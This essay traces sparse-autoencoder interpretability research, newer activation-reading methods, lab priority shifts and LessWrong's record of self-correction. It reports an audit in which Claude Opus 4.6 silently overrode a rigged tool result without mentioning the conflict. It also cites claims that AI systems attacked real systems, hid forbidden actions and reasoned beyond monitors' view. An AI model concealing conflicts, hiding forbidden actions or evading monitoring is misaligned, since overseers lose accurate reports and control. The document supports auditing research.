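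Attribution graphs were useful for checking an NLA's explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's behavior. During the audit before the model's release, researchers gave it an arithmetic problem to solve with a tool. The right answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an attribution graph. In the graph, latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was reading the problem, and they outweighed a latent for 92 on the tool's result.

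In practice, an SAE produces too much to read. With 60 latents active on each token, a 500-token reply has 30,000 activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents, but still found the work unwieldy.

Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried a simple solution called a turn-averaged SAE. They averaged a model's activations over all $n$ tokens in one message:

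$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t$$

They then trained an SAE on these averages, so that the 500-token reply would have about 60 active latents in total. They compared it with an ordinary SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The ordinary SAE's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE's most active latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor wants to know.

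Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the two SAEs on a larger set of messages. When it used the latents to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 74% with the averaged one. But when asked which latents described a message more completely, it chose the averaged ones 77% of the time.

Averaging over tokens could hide what an auditor most needs to see. In the arithmetic case, the NLA's descriptions referred to deception only on the token where Claude gave its answer. In a 500-token message, one token makes up 0.2% of the average. The judging also compared the two kinds of SAE only with each other. A language model can describe a message by reading it, as the judge had to do here, so the latents would need to reveal something that isn't apparent from the text.

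### Newer ways to read activations

NLAs compete most directly with SAEs, because they also need no labelled examples of the concepts people are looking for. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first reads an activation $x$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

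$$\lVert x - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. An SAE has the same goal but uses a list of active latents instead of an NLA's few paragraphs of text. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains that researchers can't check the description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. They can, however, check whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

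This formula doesn't require the description to be readable or true. Some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on written summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the reconstructions accounted for about 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

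The NLA helped researchers make the kind of discovery that people had wanted from SAEs. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message entirely in English. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to look for bad training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but whose replies were still in the original language.

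NLA descriptions are much easier to read than lists of latents, but they contain a lot of invented detail, and more training didn't reduce it. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. Researchers can catch this sort of mistake by reading the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking that way. The team puts more trust in general themes and in claims that recur across several tokens. It also compares the descriptions with SAE latents, which generally agree with them. SAEs are still useful for this check because a fixed rule determines whether a latent is active, so its activation can't contain invented detail, even if its label is wrong.

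Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model represents itself as being tested. They suit researchers who already have a question, but in the Russian case it is hard to see what anyone would have thought to ask. Training them also requires examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction, and that the oracles gave confident but made-up answers. A question can also contain hints that shape what the oracle makes up.

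Another alternative is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It does this by averaging how small changes in activations affect what the model computes later. An improved version, which Anthropic released in October 2026, was better at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. If Cammarata is right, researchers can also often interpret neurons directly.

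### Anthropic changes its priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing main goal of understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. SAEs were meant to serve that goal. The team now puts more weight on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. Its priorities include catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

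Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, partly because it was disappointed with SAEs. Lindsey gives more urgent reasons. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to investigate why. Models are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

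The new priorities don't rule out SAEs, and attribution graphs are well suited to explaining a single incident. But Anthropic now has less reason to improve SAEs for their own sake, and has to choose between them and its newer methods for each investigation. SAEs could benefit more if models put less of their thinking into words. The best tools in *AuditBench* relied on what models write, so they should then become less effective, and auditors would need more help from methods that read activations, including SAEs.

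## How well did the forum check its own claims?

By December 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both moved away from the goal that SAEs were meant to serve. Forum critics had been attacking that goal since 2023, but the labs' shift doesn't show that the forum checked its claims well. Labs can change course for reasons that have little to do with their critics, and some of these critics were wrong about SAEs.

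### Two markets

Forum users like to turn disagreements into forecasts because a forecast can be shown to be wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, set up a prediction market on Manifold on whether at least eight of the ten items on Casper's list would happen by 26 May 2025. The terms didn't require Anthropic to do the work, but the results had to be public and the model had to be roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Eighteen people traded. After the deadline, Mowshowitz wrote that he presumed fewer than eight had happened, gave people a few days to argue otherwise, and resolved the market to "no" on 2 June.

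The market clearly resolved to "no", but it was a weak test because Anthropic had already done the first three items and a "yes" required five of the other seven. Even if each of those seven had an independent 50% chance, the probability of a "yes" would have been only 23%. If SAEs had succeeded at four of them, the sceptics would have been embarrassed, but the market would still have resolved to "no".

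Nanda's market had the opposite problem, because a single success would be enough for a "yes". Traders bet on whether SAEs, or another kind of dictionary learning, would be used successfully on a downstream task within a year and beat the baselines. In October 2024 the market stood at 63%. Casper thought this was surprisingly low and said he would definitely bet on "yes". He also guessed from the wording that Nanda and his collaborators were already working on such a task. Five months later, Nanda's team published its negative results.

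Casper's bet wasn't necessarily bad, because a single niche success could justify a "yes". By late 2025, Goodfire's classifier for Rakuten and the hypotheses about headlines were possible examples, but a strict judge could still dispute the baselines or call the task contrived. Neither market addressed whether SAEs deserved so much of the field's effort, which was what the laboratories needed to know. That question is hard to put into a market. When a forum user objected that ambitious interpretability could be worth pursuing even if nobody fully understood a model by 2028, the reply was that prediction markets need "some bright red line" to be resolvable.

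### What the site rewarded

LessWrong's moderators promote some posts to a "curated" list. They curated the March 2025 post, in which a laboratory described its own disappointment. A moderator praised it for reporting negative results and explaining the deeper change of view that followed, and said the team seemed well calibrated about how far to change its mind. The moderators had also curated Casper's post about safety washing, which attacked another leading laboratory. They liked that he had made his predictions in advance, and thought it worth repeating that interpretability wasn't yet practically helpful, even though people had often said so.

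Smaller corrections got less attention. Subhash and Josh first published their classification results as "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" When better baselines removed most of the advantage they had reported, they changed the title, put the correction at the top and left the old title visible. In a list of Nanda's posts from spring 2025, their follow-up had 30 points and no comments, while the announcement of *SAEBench* had 82 points. The correction was exemplary, but it came from Subhash and Josh themselves, who had done better experiments with suggestions from Nanda, their supervisor.

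A commenter on the March post thought an older result from their own group should have received more attention. In 2023, the group had found that linear probes classify well but mostly pick up accidental cues, and that their directions are no good for steering. Subtracting the average of one class from the average of the other worked well for both classification and steering. The group posted this on LessWrong and included it as one figure in a larger paper. AxBench reached a similar conclusion about steering in 2025, after the field had spent more than a year looking for better directions with SAEs.

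The site also has an annual review, in which users reassess old posts and vote on them. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that 31 reviews earned prizes of $50 to $200, for a total of $2,900. Charbel-Raphaël's critique ranked 25th in the *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. A high rank means that members valued a post, which is some evidence of quality but does not establish that its claims were true.

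The written reviews are more informative. Charbel-Raphaël reviewed his own post and was still happy to have written it, but said some of its claims were now incorrect. He had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of SAEs, though he still saw big problems with them. The review of 2023 posts began at the end of 2024, so he softened his criticism only a few months before the negative results. Smith reviewed his own critique a year later and thought he should have been more confident. Both men responded sensibly to the evidence they had, but a year after publication can easily be too early to tell whether a research programme has worked.

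Google DeepMind's team gave the sceptics more direct credit. In its December 2025 post, the team thanks nine people by name for making its points earlier and influencing its thinking, among them Shlegeris, Greenblatt, Casper, Marks and Potts. Four of the nine had also commented on a draft. The team separately thanks Rohin Shah for "being right about many of these points well before we were". Such generous credit gives other people a reason to voice unpopular doubts. Hendrycks and Charbel-Raphaël aren't on the list, but the team adds at the end of it that there were probably many others.

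### Was it all foreseeable?

Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly but was much harder on the community. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a "genius worship culture", mentioning Olah as a close friend of the community's inner circle. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 list of research priorities, because he was already sceptical of it.

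He deserves credit for that judgement, but it was about a whole field, and he made it before anyone on the forum was discussing SAEs. The people who looked closely at SAEs were less sure. In December 2023, ryan_greenblatt and colleagues opened their debate with a sceptic saying that it's hard to be very confident a new field won't work, and that the first dictionary-learning results were, overall, a reason for more optimism. Casper would have bet on SAEs ten months later. Google DeepMind's team had expected SAE probes to do better on out-of-distribution data.

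However, Greenblatt and Shlegeris foresaw parts of the outcome. In that debate, they predicted that linear probes would work better than autoencoders, and the closest test so far supports them. Their prediction was specific enough that a test could have shown it to be wrong, so it is better evidence of foresight than a general distrust of interpretability.

The charge of deference is harder to dismiss. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher who blogs as agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the many excitable young people he was mentoring. This is one person's impression, and Hendrycks had a different admired figure in mind. But it fits Charbel-Raphaël's worry in 2023 that interpretability was drawing people away from other work. Many newcomers worked on interpretability even though readers upvoted criticism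 of it.

If people took up SAEs because Nanda was excited about them, some may have dropped them because he no longer was. In agarriga's account, the turning point was Google DeepMind's post, after which people began telling him that SAEs don't work and implying that he should do something else. He considers this an overcorrection. SAEs had never helped his own research, but he still thinks they are the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses. If deference did drive the change, the field could have ended up allocating its effort better without its members having weighed the evidence any more carefully. Four days before the negative results came out, Nanda had posted an essay warning against this kind of deference, *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*. It was popular, with 288 points in the same spring list.

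### Two years from objection to action

The forum's main objections were public long before Google DeepMind announced its decision.

| Objection | Published | Months until the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Casper: interpretability tools must compete with simpler methods on engineering tasks | February 2023 | 25 |
| Charbel-Raphaël: other methods can probably do whatever you want from interpretability better | August 2023 | 19 |
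| Greenblatt and Shlegeris: a linear probe would detect bad thoughts better than an autoencoder | December 2023 | 15 |

Anthropic took until December 2026, almost four years after Casper's series began. Lindsey mostly cited recent developments, so the old objections may have had little influence.

Some of the delay was unavoidable. In February 2023 nobody had good SAEs for a capable language model, so nobody could run the tests that later produced evidence against them. By the summer of 2024 this was a much weaker excuse, and Google DeepMind's team has since said that it progressed more slowly that year than it could have.

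The team changed its mind because of experiments. In his talk on the change, Nanda says that testing SAEs on tasks was a much more productive way to do research. Another team had also changed course because of its results a few years earlier. One of its members, reviewing its paper on how to measure an explanation, wrote that the core contribution had been negative results about interpretability, which led the team to give up interpretability work within months.

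Arguments still mattered because they helped researchers decide which experiments to run. Nanda took part in the 2023 debate where the sceptics brought up linear probes, and his team's main test used a linear probe as the baseline. The team thanked the sceptics, which suggests that the debate influenced this choice. Theory alone can also change what researchers work on. According to agarriga, a group led by Lee Sharkey, first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave up on SAEs because of its views about what concepts in language models are. It turned to splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations.

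Joseph Bloom, an SAE researcher, agreed that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had mostly applied existing techniques to a larger model. But he called it unproductive to criticise the paper for not proving that interpretability was useful if that had never been the intention. That is a fair defence of the paper, but someone deciding what to fund eventually needs to know whether the whole line of work is leading anywhere.

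### Critics who were also colleagues

Much of the argument happened where most readers couldn't see it. Marks and Nanda discussed the harmful-intent experiment on X, and their exchange is on the forum only because Marks copied it over. He admitted there that he had been leaving his views on which tasks suit interpretability in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages". If he had published his rules for choosing tasks a year earlier, the team might have picked a task from which it could learn more about SAEs.

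Private discussion also makes it hard to check who believed what. Marks supported his claim that he had never expected highly accurate explanations by quoting messages he had sent to Nanda after *Sparse Feature Circuits* came out. Nanda was in the same discussion and could have corrected him, but other readers had to take the quotation on trust.

Critics also worked with the researchers they criticised. Charbel-Raphaël thanked both Casper and Nanda for feedback on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which attacks Nanda's list of reasons for doing interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has Casper and Bushnaq as co-authors alongside Nanda and Conmy of Google DeepMind and Batson and Lindsey of Anthropic. Sharkey and colleagues could therefore list the weaknesses of SAEs with the agreement of people who had built them, although readers can't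 tell from a paper with so many authors how strongly any one of them held a view.

These ties probably made the criticism better informed. Because of them, the strongest negative evidence came from people who wanted SAEs to succeed, which makes it more believable. Subhash and Josh began their study in a two-week sprint under Nanda's mentorship, so one of the most thorough tests of SAEs came from the same network that agarriga credits with spreading them. But people who talk to each other all the time can share blind spots. Hendrycks, who was outside that circle, was the one who said bluntly that the community admired the wrong things.

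Some of the checking happened outside the forum. Kantamneni and colleagues published their classification study at ICML, and Sharkey and colleagues published theirs in a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, eight months after the preprint. But the harmful-intent experiment, which greatly influenced opinions, appeared only as a post. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) described it in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* as part of a list of snippets that they hadn't considered a good fit for a paper. Without the forum, outsiders might never have read it. Commenters discussed what the result meant and corrected a mislabelled figure, but they didn't repeat the experiment.

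This one dispute is not enough to judge such forums by. It is well known because two laboratories changed direction, and objections that turn out to be wrong are less likely to be remembered. Even in this dispute, Casper's complaint that mechanistic work didn't scale became much weaker within 15 months. A fair assessment would count how many of the confident objections posted on the forum in 2023, across many subjects, turned out to be right. It would also compare the forum with fields that rely on journals. By their standards, two years from an objection to a change of policy might be slow or remarkably fast.
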